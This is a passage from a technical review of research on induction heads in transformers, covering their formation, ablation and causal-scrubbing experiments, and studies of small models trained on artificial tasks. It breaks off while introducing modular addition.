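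If size makes no difference, the shared window in Olsson and colleagues' models is less surprising. Their models had the same context length and, early in training, about the same number of tokens per update, so one would expect induction heads to form at about the same time in every ordinary model with at least two layers. The evidence about what induction heads do then comes from each model's score rising along with its own induction heads, and the similar timing across models of different depths is not separate evidence.

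The prediction for those models is also much too early. The equation, which marks only the start of the rise, gives 360 million tokens, but the phase change began at a billion or more. The models' passages of 8,192 tokens were four times longer than any the researchers used to fit the equation. The slow warm-up may also have contributed, since it lasted 1.5 billion tokens, compared with about 10 million in Aoyama and colleagues' runs. Their equation therefore seems to need at least one more term to predict timing across laboratories.

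All the models behind the equation have MLP layers. Without matching attention-only runs, one can't tell whether MLP layers affect the timing.

### Which text produces induction heads

Batch size and passage length affect when induction heads form, but the training text determines whether they form at all. Aoyama and colleagues found none in models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer. Lieberum, however, had seen a model learn induction on an artificial dataset with sequences of only four tokens. He argued that the minimum length depends on how useful induction is for the data, and short stretches of ordinary text contain few repeated token pairs.

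To test the role of repetition, the researchers kept the passage length fixed and changed the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster but had no clear effect on when it began to rise. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

They then separated two properties of the text. Frequency is how often the current token has appeared earlier in the passage. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. They generated text with chosen values of each, using word-pair statistics from real English, and trained 60 models on it.

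Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. A frequency of 10% with a reliability of 30% produces as many repeated pairs (3% of tokens) as a frequency of 30% with a reliability of 10%, but induction heads formed only in the first case. This makes sense because a head that copies the earlier continuation is wrong 70% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. According to the fitted curve, a model reaches half of the maximum prefix-matching score at a reliability of about 37% when the frequency is 10%, but needs about 89% when the frequency is 1%.

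Repetition alone was also not enough in fully artificial text. When each token was independent of the one before it, except in the repetitions that the researchers added, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. Some of the researchers' other measures showed partial induction in these models. Two other properties of natural language, groups of words that behave alike and a few very common words among many rare ones, made a difference only in borderline cases. With a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, induction heads formed only in the artificial text that had both properties.

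## Removing heads and changing the architecture in small models

Induction heads and the in-context learning score rise together during training, but this doesn't prove that the score depends on the heads. Olsson and colleagues tested whether it does by removing heads from their small models one at a time, and by changing the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran finer experiments on two-layer attention-only models to find out what information induction heads use.

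### Two ways to remove a head

Olsson and colleagues remove (ablate) a head by replacing the vector it writes to the residual stream with zeros. This can change both where later heads attend and what they copy. The researchers describe two methods, only one of which lets later heads change where they attend.

Full ablation takes one run. The researcher sets the head's output to zero and runs the rest of the model as usual, so later heads compute their queries, keys and values from the altered residual stream.

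Pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs:

1. Run the model normally, save every attention pattern and discard the predictions.
2. Run it again on the same text with the head's output set to zero, and make every head use its saved pattern.

In the second run, later heads attend exactly where they did before, so removing the head changes only what they copy. In an attention-only model, ignoring layer normalisation, this is the same as subtracting from the logits the contribution of every path through the head.

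The two methods can give very different results for a previous-token head. Take the earlier example of the sequence A B C A, where a match scores 5 and full attention to a token adds 4 to its logit. If the previous-token head only supplies the induction head's keys, the induction head adds these amounts to the logits:

| Head removed | Method | Attention on B | Added to B | Added to A | Added to C |
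|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.98 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Previous-token head | Full | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Previous-token head | Pattern-preserving | 0.98 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Induction head | Either | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fully ablating the previous-token head removes the match, so all four positions score zero and the induction head spreads its attention evenly. Its output then favours A, because A occurs twice. Pattern-preserving ablation changes nothing, because the saved attention pattern already contains the previous-token head's contribution.

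The main results in the 2022 paper all use pattern-preserving ablation, so they don't measure what a previous-token head contributes to induction through K-composition. A head with almost no effect in those results could still be essential to the circuit. The induction heads in the small attention-only models are in the last layer, where the choice of ablation method makes no difference because no later head reads their output.

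### Results in attention-only models

Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads more than 50,000 times. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

The researchers also checked whether removing an induction head undid the phase change more generally. For each of 10,000 tokens, they measured how much the loss changed from the start to the end of the phase change, then compared these changes with those caused by removing each head. Removing an induction head tended to change the losses in the opposite direction, so tokens that had become easier to predict during the phase change became harder again, and vice versa.

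A good reason to trust head removal in models without MLP layers is that the direct path carries only the current token, so any benefit from context has to come through the heads. When the attention patterns are held fixed, the heads' contributions to the logits are also nearly additive.

Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. This looks like an improvement, but the score is a difference between two losses and can rise while both get worse. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and a researcher removes a head that helps with common phrases. The losses might rise to 3.3 and 2.8:

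$$3.0 - 2.6 = 0.4 \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad 3.3 - 2.8 = 0.5$$

Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. When the general knowledge is damaged, the context can partly compensate, and the model has more context at the 500th token than at the 50th.

Removing heads one at a time can also understate their importance. If two induction heads copy the same token and one is removed, the other may still produce most of their combined effect, and the final layer normalisation may scale up its output. The six-layer attention-only model developed a head in the second half of training that was not an induction head, yet removing it also resembled reversing the phase change, for reasons that remain unexplained.

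### Results in models with MLP layers

Removing induction heads also lowered the score in small models with MLP layers, which is strong evidence that the heads contribute to it. Olsson and colleagues called the evidence that the heads are the main mechanism only suggestive.

The non-linear step in MLP layers can make one head's importance depend on another's, so removing heads one at a time may understate what they contribute. Removing a head may also lower the score by more than the head's real contribution, because the removal can shift the inputs of many neurons and disrupt them, even if the head did nothing useful for the prediction.

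In the four-layer model with MLP layers, the effects of removing heads were much less sharply peaked than in any other model. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. The researchers could not explain either result, and because they trained each model only once, it is unknown whether the results would recur.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) set the output of the strongest induction head to zero in each of eight small public models with MLP layers, and compared the effect on an artificial copying task with that of removing each of 24 random heads. Removing the induction head had a significantly larger effect than removing random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Removing the whole MLP layer next to the induction head reduced the copying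 score by about as much as removing the head, or by more. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 2.16 when the MLP layer was removed and by 1.41 when the head was removed.

These figures show that a head doesn't necessarily do a task alone just because removing it has a large effect. They don't show that MLP layers do the copying, because an MLP layer is much larger than one head and later layers may depend on it for many unrelated reasons. Results vary even more in larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the gain from repetition by between 3.6% and 63.7%, depending on the model.

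### Letting one layer perform induction

An ordinary induction head needs an earlier layer because its keys have to contain information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues built this into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces its key at position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\, k^h_{j-1}$$

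Each head $h$ has one learned number, $\alpha^h$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a weight between 0 and 1. The first position keeps its ordinary key because no position comes before it.

Suppose the text is a start token followed by A B C A. The last A's query scores 10 against A's key and 0 against any other key, and the head has learned a weight of 0.2. At B's position, the mixed key is one fifth B's key and four fifths A's key, so it scores 8. Both A positions score 2, and the start token and C score 0. The head gives B more than 99% of its attention, so it only has to copy B. One head in one layer therefore performs induction without a previous-token head or K-composition.

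The experiment could distinguish between two hypotheses. If induction heads are the main source of the higher score, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If induction heads are one of several major sources, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

| Layers | Ordinary keys | Smeared keys |
|---|---|---|
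| 1 | No phase change | Phase change |
| 2 | Phase change at the usual time | Phase change earlier |

The results fit the hypothesis that induction heads are the main source. One sentence in the paper extends the two-layer result to "larger models", but elsewhere the paper says it presents smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

The smeared-key result also helps address the most serious alternative explanation of the phase change, which is that the model is learning to combine heads from different layers in general. The one-layer model with smeared keys still went through the phase change, even though it has no other layer to combine heads with. So in models this small, combining heads across layers isn't necessary for the improvement.

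The result is less specific to induction than it may seem. Induction is the most obvious use of smeared keys, and induction heads did form, but smeared keys also let a head use the preceding token for other purposes. For instance, a head could look for any word that came after "Mr", whatever the current token is.

Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large rise in the score. A larger model might have this mechanism and several others, or use it early in training and something else later. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

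### Replacing attention with an idealised pattern

Removing a head shows that it matters but not which part of its behaviour matters. Adam Scherlis of Redwood reported a more specific test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood had trained its own two-layer attention-only transformers and reliably found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each.

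The researchers replaced a head's attention scores with a simple rule, left the rest of the model alone, and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{loss without the head} - \text{loss with the rule}}{\text{loss without the head} - \text{original loss}}$$

A share of 100% means the rule works as well as the head's real attention, and 0% means it works no better than having no head.

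For the previous-token head, a rule that always attends to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, the rule was to attend to the first token and to any token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which recovered about 65%. The heads also matched longer patterns, in which the current token and the one before it had occurred together earlier. Including these matches recovered another 10%.

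The simple description of a previous-token head therefore accounts for almost all of the head's effect on loss in these models. For an induction head, the simple description leaves out about a third of what the head's attention contributes, and still leaves out about a quarter when it includes longer matches.

Redwood also confirmed the mechanism in the weights. The previous-token head copies information about a token into a separate part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK circuit translates that information back into a form it can compare with the current token. The OV circuit mostly copies the attended token, but it also raises the logits of some tokens with similar meanings.

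### Causal scrubbing

The idealised patterns specify where a head attends, but not which earlier parts of the model supply the information. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test explanations that include this detail. An explanation implies that some of a model's internal values don't matter for the behaviour. If the explanation is correct, replacing those values with the values from a different passage should leave the behaviour unchanged.

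Using another passage has an advantage over using zeros, because setting a head's output to zero may cause unusual behaviour in later layers if the head never outputs zeros in normal use. Part of the damage may then come from the test itself. The replacement also determines what the test measures. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, with prompts that end in a number and a hyphen. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the number that one head received lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the head a different number left it at 88.0%. The head seems to help recognise that a number is present, but which number it is hardly matters for this result.

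*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model. The researchers identified one previous-token head and two induction heads from their attention patterns. They tested the model on passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Each passage ended in a token after which induction usually predicts the next token better than bigram statistics do. The researchers chose these tokens from general statistics, without checking whether induction gave the right answer in each passage.

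The model's loss on this text was 0.160 nats. When the induction heads received an unrelated passage and the rest of the model received the correct one, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation of the heads has to account for this difference of 0.053 nats.

The researchers began with the standard account of induction. According to it, the induction heads get their queries and values directly from the token embeddings, and their keys from what the previous-token head copied. They replaced all other inputs with those from the unrelated passage. This restored only 35% of the difference, which leaves a loss of about 0.194. They then refined the account:

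| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Average effect of all first-layer heads on the same tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Actual attention of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified, the fourth averaged again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
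| A rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Each of the first three columns shows the result of testing one input with the other two left intact. In every row, the combined figure is within 1.5 percentage points of the product of these three results. For the standard account, $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 \approx 0.36$. Its low combined figure therefore comes from three partial failures that compound, the largest of which is in the queries.

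The largest improvement came from including the other first-layer heads. Many of them attend partly to the current token, so they add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. During training, the induction heads apparently adapted to read these copies as well as the original embedding. Allowing three tokens instead of one then covered longer matches, such as "D" and "urs" before "ley".

Three of the first-layer heads posed a different problem because they attend to every earlier copy of the current token. If "Democratic" appears four times, they may divide their attention among all four. In the first layer every copy has the same embedding, so the output is the same as if the head had attended only to the current token. Averaging the attention pattern over other passages breaks this equivalence because it spreads attention across unrelated positions. Treating the three heads as if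 they always attended to the current token solved the problem for the queries.

This is why the fifth row is an advance on the fourth despite its lower figure. The fourth row leaves the behavior of four heads unrestricted, so it is a less specific account of how they work. The fifth tests a specific hypothesis about their behavior and still recovers 86%.

The final refinement accounted for the fact that the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two meaningless pieces, and at "ve" the head skips them and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". A rough rule that sorted positions into typical and unusual raised the figure for keys from 91% to 94%. The post's discussion gives this change as 94% to 97%, which doesn't match its listed results.

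These exceptions can be reconciled with the 99% that Redwood recovered by making the previous-token head perfectly regular. That earlier test gave the head an ideal pattern, whereas causal scrubbing gave it the pattern from another passage, which might contain an exception exactly where the induction head needed a match. Part of the standard account's apparent failure may therefore come from exceptions brought in from other text.

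Some of the researchers behind the 2022 paper were roughly right when they guessed in advance how much the standard account would recover, so they evidently already regarded it as a simplification. The figures also come from text chosen to suit induction, and the recovered share was lower when Redwood evaluated the explanations on all tokens.

### Path patching and repeated words

Path patching is a simpler form of causal scrubbing that tests which routes through a model matter. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. The input $x$ can reach the output by four paths:

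$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The subscripts mark four copies of the same input. If all four copies hold the original passage, the formula gives the normal output. To test whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ wrote, researchers replace the passage in $x_3$ and keep the other three copies unchanged. If the output stays the same, that path is unimportant for this text.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to what appears to be the same two-layer model, now using every one of the first 300 tokens in 100,000 passages. Their measure, path patching, was stricter because it averaged the size of the changes in loss on individual tokens. If a replacement raised the loss by 0.1 on one token and lowered it by 0.1 on another, its error was 0.1, whereas causal scrubbing would have counted it as perfect because it compared only average losses.

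By this measure, the standard account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding the other first-layer heads' copies of the relevant tokens raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing matches over three tokens raised it to 55.2%. The order of the improvements agrees with the causal scrubbing results, but the two experiments probably used the same model, so this isn't independent confirmation.

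To find what was missing, the researchers looked for tokens that the original model predicted better than the simplified one. These were often words that had already appeared in the passage, such as "Newport", even where the current token gave no match. They concluded that one of the two induction heads also does what they call parroting, or predicting that any word already seen will occur again. The head can do this by attending more to words that tend to recur, regardless of the current token. Allowing the head to use this information raised the explained share to 73.5%.

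Results on two smaller sets of tokens support this interpretation. On tokens where induction was useful, the account without parroting left an error of 0.219 nats out of 0.907, so it explained about 76%. On tokens where copying any earlier token was useful, it left an error of 0.777 nats out of 1.444, so it explained only 46%.

The percentages for the full set are less certain. The paper gives the baseline effect of the induction heads as 0.702 nats in the text and 0.432 in a table, and neither value yields 55.2% when combined with the error listed in that table. If all the explanations share the same baseline, their ranking doesn't depend on its value.

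Even a share of 100% would show only that the chosen paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote in which all the voters agree. Any majority is enough to determine the outcome, so testing one can't reveal the other voters. The result also applies only to the kind of text used in the test.

Removing a head removes everything it does. If Anthropic's induction heads also parrot, some of the in-context learning score lost by removing them comes from general copying, and the test on repeated random tokens would not reveal this. The amount is probably modest, because one-layer models also contain heads that copy earlier words without induction, and these models' in-context learning scores remain low throughout training.

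## Training small models on artificial tasks

Researchers who train a small model on artificial data write the rule that generates each sequence, so they can work out the ideal prediction and measure how close the model comes to it. They can't calculate the ideal prediction for web text, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd result reflects a flaw in the model or a pattern in the text that nobody noticed. With artificial data, they can also change one property of the data at a time, or add and remove MLP layers while the task stays the same. But the data contain only what the researchers put in, so a result may depend on details of the rule that have no counterpart in language.

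### Common pairs and pairs learned from context

Predicting the next word in ordinary text depends on both general word statistics and the specific passage. "The" is a reasonable guess after "to" in almost any document, but "Mary" is a good guess only if the passage has mentioned Mary. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task that requires both kinds of information. Its sequences are 256 characters long and mostly follow bigram statistics taken from Shakespeare, but in each sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters always has the same successor, chosen at random for that sequence. For example, if "a" is a trigger with successor "q", then "q" follows every "a". The model can only guess what follows the first "a", but it can predict what follows each later "a" by looking back at an earlier one.

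A two-layer transformer with MLP layers and one head per layer predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and 95% when the triggers also varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. The two-layer models formed a previous-token head and an induction head. The induction head matched only the trigger characters when these were constant, but matched any repeated character when they varied, and the model then had to select between copying and the usual bigram prediction. An induction head that matches only constant triggers would probably fail the standard test on repeated random tokens, even though it performs induction on its training data.

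To follow the learning in detail, the researchers simplified the model until each job belonged to one matrix. They kept the embeddings and several other matrices at their random starting values and replaced the MLP layers with a single linear layer. Four matrices remained to train, which had to find the previous token, match the trigger, copy its successor and store the common bigrams. Each can work as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ as a sum:

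$$W = \sum_i v_i u_i^\top, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W u_k \approx v_k$$

The second part holds when the $u_i$ have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another, as random high-dimensional vectors are. The researchers could therefore check at any point in training how many of the correct pairs each matrix had stored.

The model learned the common bigrams quickly and induction more slowly. In a separate experiment without the linear layer, the researchers froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps to see which depended on which. The attention matrices learned nothing until the copying matrix had learned its pairs. The copying matrix could learn while attention was still spread evenly over the sequence, because the correct next character always appears somewhere in the sequence and other characters may not. It was then easier to learn the matching matrix before the previous-token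 matrix than after it, so training worked backwards through the circuit.

This seems to contradict the results from the 3-million-parameter language model, in which previous-token heads appeared a stage before induction heads, but the two studies measured different things. Bietti and colleagues checked the weights of each part separately, whereas researchers usually recognise an induction head by where it attends. A second-layer head can't attend to the right place until a previous-token head supplies its keys, even if its own weights are already close to their final values.

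Induction formed more slowly when there were fewer triggers, when the triggers were rare characters, or when they changed between sequences. Models trained on successors drawn evenly from all characters copied well in general, but those trained on successors that followed ordinary bigram statistics did worse when the successor was unusual.

The results were similar in a more realistic model with a non-linear MLP layer, layer normalisation and no frozen weights. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head still did most of the attending to the previous token, but several second-layer heads shared the induction. The one-to-one match between jobs and components therefore came partly from giving the model only one head per layer.

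### What the MLP layers learn

In that task, the common bigrams and the triggers mostly apply at different positions. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) has both apply at the same position. After a trigger, the next token is equally likely to be the successor chosen for that sequence or a generic token, which is the same in every sequence and represents a word like "the". An ideal model gives each a probability of one half, and a two-layer transformer with MLP layers learned to do so.

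When the researchers removed the second MLP layer from the trained model, the probability of the sequence's own successor rose to about 0.98. That layer had been supplying the generic prediction, while the second-layer head attended only to the sequence's own successor, even though the generic token followed the trigger just as often.

The model learned the generic token within about five steps and induction much later. An MLP layer can learn the generic token easily because the same token follows the trigger in every sequence. An attention layer starts by averaging over many positions, which makes the association between the trigger and the generic token harder to detect. The researchers prove a version of this for a simplified model.

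They also replaced one of the MLP layers with a linear layer, which changed where the generic prediction came from:

| First layer's feed-forward part | Second layer's feed-forward part | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MLP | Mostly generic predictions | Almost always correct |
| MLP | Linear | More correct predictions, with the lowest loss | More correct predictions |
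| Linear | MLP | More generic predictions | More correct predictions |

"Correct" here means the successor chosen for that sequence. Removing the first MLP layer from the standard model made it worse at using context, so that layer did more than store a common association. A strict division in which MLP layers hold general statistics and attention layers handle context is therefore too simple.

Attention-only models can also learn both kinds of prediction. In one such model, the researchers kept only the strongest directions of one matrix in the first attention layer. Keeping 5% of them slightly improved the model's correct predictions, but keeping 1% ruined its performance. The generic association seems to occupy weaker directions of a matrix that the model also needs for context, so removing it cleanly is harder than removing an MLP layer.

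### From the artificial task to pretrained models

Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of simplification to MLP layers in pretrained models. In Pythia-1B, cutting one MLP matrix to a small fraction of its directions lowered the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. They also tested 100 sentences in which the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person mentioned. At training step 14,000, the correct name was 2.3 times as likely as "the" in the full model and 12.3 times as likely after the cut. As in the artificial task, Pythia-1B learned the generic word first. It began predicting "the" after about 10 steps but started to solve the name task only after about 2,000.

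These results are consistent with those from the small models, but they are weaker evidence. The researchers searched for the best layer and the best amount to cut for each model and task, so the figures show what a well-chosen cut can do, not what MLP layers do in general. The Madrid example also differs from the artificial task, because "Spain" is not in the prompt and the model has to supply it from its weights. Chen and colleagues count it as reasoning from context because the answer depends on combining "Madrid" with "located in". But the full model continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", so it had already connected Madrid with Spain, and the cut mainly made the word come sooner.

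On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the benefit depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained. With one example, the cut raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%, and that of two Llama 3.1 models by 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points. With four or eight examples, it lowered the accuracy of all three models, by up to 2.7 points. Eight is the standard number for this test, so the method doesn't improve the models' performance in the standard setup. The cut appears to remove something that helps the models when they have plenty of context.

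### Induction as counting

In the first of these tasks, each trigger has only one successor within a sequence, so finding a single earlier occurrence is enough. Words in real text have several possible successors, and a good prediction should reflect how often each has occurred. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this with two-layer attention-only models in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They generated each sequence from a new Markov chain with randomly chosen probabilities. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Most of their chains had two or three states.

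The best prediction comes from counting. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times that state $j$ has followed state $i$ in the sequence so far, $N_i$ the total number of transitions from $i$, and $k$ the number of states. Then

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

Suppose the current state is 2, and that earlier 2s were followed by state 1 five times, by state 2 once and by state 3 never. Adding 1 to each count gives the best probabilities for the next state, which are 6/9 for state 1, 2/9 for state 2 and 1/9 for state 3. The 1 is added because state 3 may be able to follow state 2 even though it hasn't yet.

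The trained models came close to this with an ordinary induction circuit, whose second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current state. If the second layer divides its attention equally among these six tokens and copies them, the predicted probabilities are 5/6, 1/6 and 0. In a short sequence these differ from the ideal prediction, but the difference shrinks as the counts grow. Edelman and colleagues call a head that attends this way a statistical induction head.

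The models first gave every state the same probability, then predicted each state according to its overall frequency in the sequence. They did this for a long time before switching abruptly to the correct method, which a one-layer model never learned.

The researchers suspected that the intermediate solution was delaying the correct one. They trained other models on chains whose overall state frequencies contained no useful information. These models learned the correct method much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. A partly successful method can therefore delay a better one. However, this task has only a few successive solutions, whereas language offers many partial solutions, and learning one might help a model learn others.

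The researchers also analysed a much simpler model mathematically. They found that partway through training, its first layer attended more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only the token one position back is useful. They then found the same pattern in the real transformers shortly before the induction circuit formed. This supports the analysis better than agreement with the loss curve alone, because nobody would have expected the pattern from the task.

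In a harder version, the next state depended on the previous two states. Models with three heads per layer learned it in four stages, each after the first using one more token of context. Models with one head per layer never learned to use more than the current state.

### Recognising a familiar source

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, a 2025 follow-up, points out that this work assumed unlimited data and did not examine what happens when the distribution of chains changes. With a new chain for every sequence, a model has nothing to memorise. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, instead drew their training sequences from a limited set of chains with ten states each. A model could then either estimate the probabilities from the sequence, as before, or recognise which of the known chains had produced it and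 recall that chain's probabilities. Recognition predicts well from shorter sequences but fails on unfamiliar chains.

Their transformer has two layers, each with attention and an MLP layer. To find the circuits, the researchers replaced the information passing along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They found four strategies:

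| Strategy | Information used | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from overall frequencies | How often each state has occurred | First attention layer and first MLP layer |
| Recognise from overall frequencies | The same, plus the current state | First attention layer and both MLP layers |
| Estimate from neighbouring pairs | What followed the current state before | Previous-token head and induction head |
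| Recognise from neighbouring pairs | Pairs from across the whole sequence | Both attention layers and both MLP layers |

All the models began with the first strategy. Those trained on few chains then learned to recognise them, first from overall frequencies and gradually from pairs. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to induction. Models trained on an intermediate number of chains formed an induction head and generalised well to new chains for a while, but lost this ability as they memorised the training chains.

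The pair-based recognition circuit builds an internal summary of the chain from the whole sequence and uses it to adjust the model's predictions. Gibson and colleagues report that this circuit needs both attention layers and both MLP layers, so Edelman and colleagues could not have found it in their attention-only models. The two studies also used different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the MLP layers.

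The induction circuit also differed from its attention-only version. The second layer's queries, keys and values mostly passed through the first MLP layer, although induction doesn't require an MLP layer. The researchers' mathematical account of why induction forms abruptly uses a simplified model without MLP layers, so it leaves out the path through the MLP.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

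Most experiments of this kind examine a model after training or at points saved during training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened while the model was training. They trained two-layer attention-only models on short sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The images are handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, which a separate, frozen network converts into vectors. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model can find the right one only by matching the third image with an earlier one and copying its label.

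The models first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, they formed induction heads and reached 99.99%. They also did well on 100 image classes they had never seen and on label pairs held out of training. This shows that the circuit had learned a general way to match and copy within this format.

All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest head lowered performance by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. But the strongest head alone achieved about 98%, as did the other seven together. Removing heads one at a time therefore hid most of their importance, and may also have done so in Olsson and colleagues' experiments on language models.

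The extra heads were not needed for learning either. When the researchers kept only one second-layer head active throughout training, any of the eight could learn the task, though more slowly than all eight together. The first layer had three previous-token heads, and a single induction head could use more than one of them.

To find out why the change is abrupt, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed chosen internal values at what a finished circuit would produce, from the first step of training, and let the model learn the rest. For these experiments they kept only the strongest second-layer head:

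| Parts fixed from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Everything except copying the label | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
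| The first layer's contribution and copying | Almost smoothly |

The researchers concluded that the model has to learn three operations together: copying the previous token in the first layer, matching queries with keys, and copying the label to the output. It can learn each one fairly smoothly once the other two are in place.

A simple product shows why learning all three together causes a plateau. If the circuit's strength is $a \times b \times c$ and each factor starts at 0.1, doubling $a$ raises the product only from 0.001 to 0.002. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the same change raises it from 0.1 to 0.2. Progress is therefore slow while all three are weak and speeds up as they grow, so the loss can change abruptly even if no single part of the circuit does.

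Changes to the data also affected the three parts differently. More image classes slowed the matching, more labels slowed the copying, and either change delayed the final circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might likewise delay induction heads in language models, but they did not test this. Their sequences all have the same length and layout, which makes the previous-token head's task easier than it is in text.

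### Matching without repeated tokens

All these tasks contain exact repetitions or a small set of familiar items. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) removes both by using sequences of random vectors instead of tokens. The last vector is statistically related to one earlier vector at a hidden position, and the model has to predict a quantity calculated from the vector that follows the earlier one. The model has no fixed pairs to memorise and can identify the earlier vector only by comparing it with the last one.

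The researchers trained transformers with 2 to 32 layers, using the Llama 3 and GPT-2 designs, which both include MLP layers. They used an attention-only model just for their mathematical analysis. Whenever a transformer solved the task, its loss fell abruptly after a plateau, and its previous-token and induction scores rose at the same time. The previous-token heads were always in an earlier layer than the induction heads. Several kinds of model without attention did much worse with similar resources.

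They then took a trained Llama-style model, froze everything inside it and trained only new input and output layers on the Omniglot images. The model learned the new task quickly, which suggests that the circuit does general matching and copying and does not depend on special properties of the random vectors.

The result is reliable partly because Gonon and colleagues designed the task to close off shortcuts, so that the two-head circuit would be the natural solution. Their experiments show that transformers with MLP layers can still learn this circuit, even when the models are much deeper. They provide less evidence about how strongly training on language, which has many shortcuts, pushes a model towards the same circuit.

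### Two solutions to the same name task

The symbolic name task that Adhikari used shows how much a model's solution can depend on its training. In the English version, the model has to name the person mentioned only once. Other researchers found that GPT-2 Small does this with a 26-head circuit. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer later heads away from it, and those later heads copy the remaining name.

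Adhikari's one-layer model, which has no MLP layers or layer normalisation, does it in one step by adding the outputs of its two heads. Neither head depends on the other's output.

Adhikari's task is much simpler than GPT-2 Small's, though. GPT-2 Small has to handle varied sentences and thousands of names, and it learned the skill as a small part of predicting web text. Adhikari's sequences contain only six possible names, always in the same three places. When he gave every name the same embedding, the first head still attended to the first two places, so it was relying on position. A model trained without position information reached only about 70% accuracy.

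The task also has only 60 possible sequences (30 ordered pairs of names, with either name repeated), and every training batch contained all of them. The model's perfect accuracy therefore shows that two heads can fit all 60 sequences, but not that they learned a rule that would work on unseen pairs of names. Testing that would require keeping some pairs out of training, as Singh and colleagues did with their labels.

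Adhikari suggests that the circuits in large models may be more complicated than the task requires because those models have to learn many tasks at once. This is possible, but his comparison can't distinguish that explanation from the task being harder in real sentences. One could test it by giving the small model longer, more varied templates and checking whether extra steps appear.

### Two ways to add on a clock

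Models with different architectures can learn different algorithms for the same task. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Earlier work had found that small transformers treat each number as an angle and add the angles. Eight o'clock is at 240° and six o'clock is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock.

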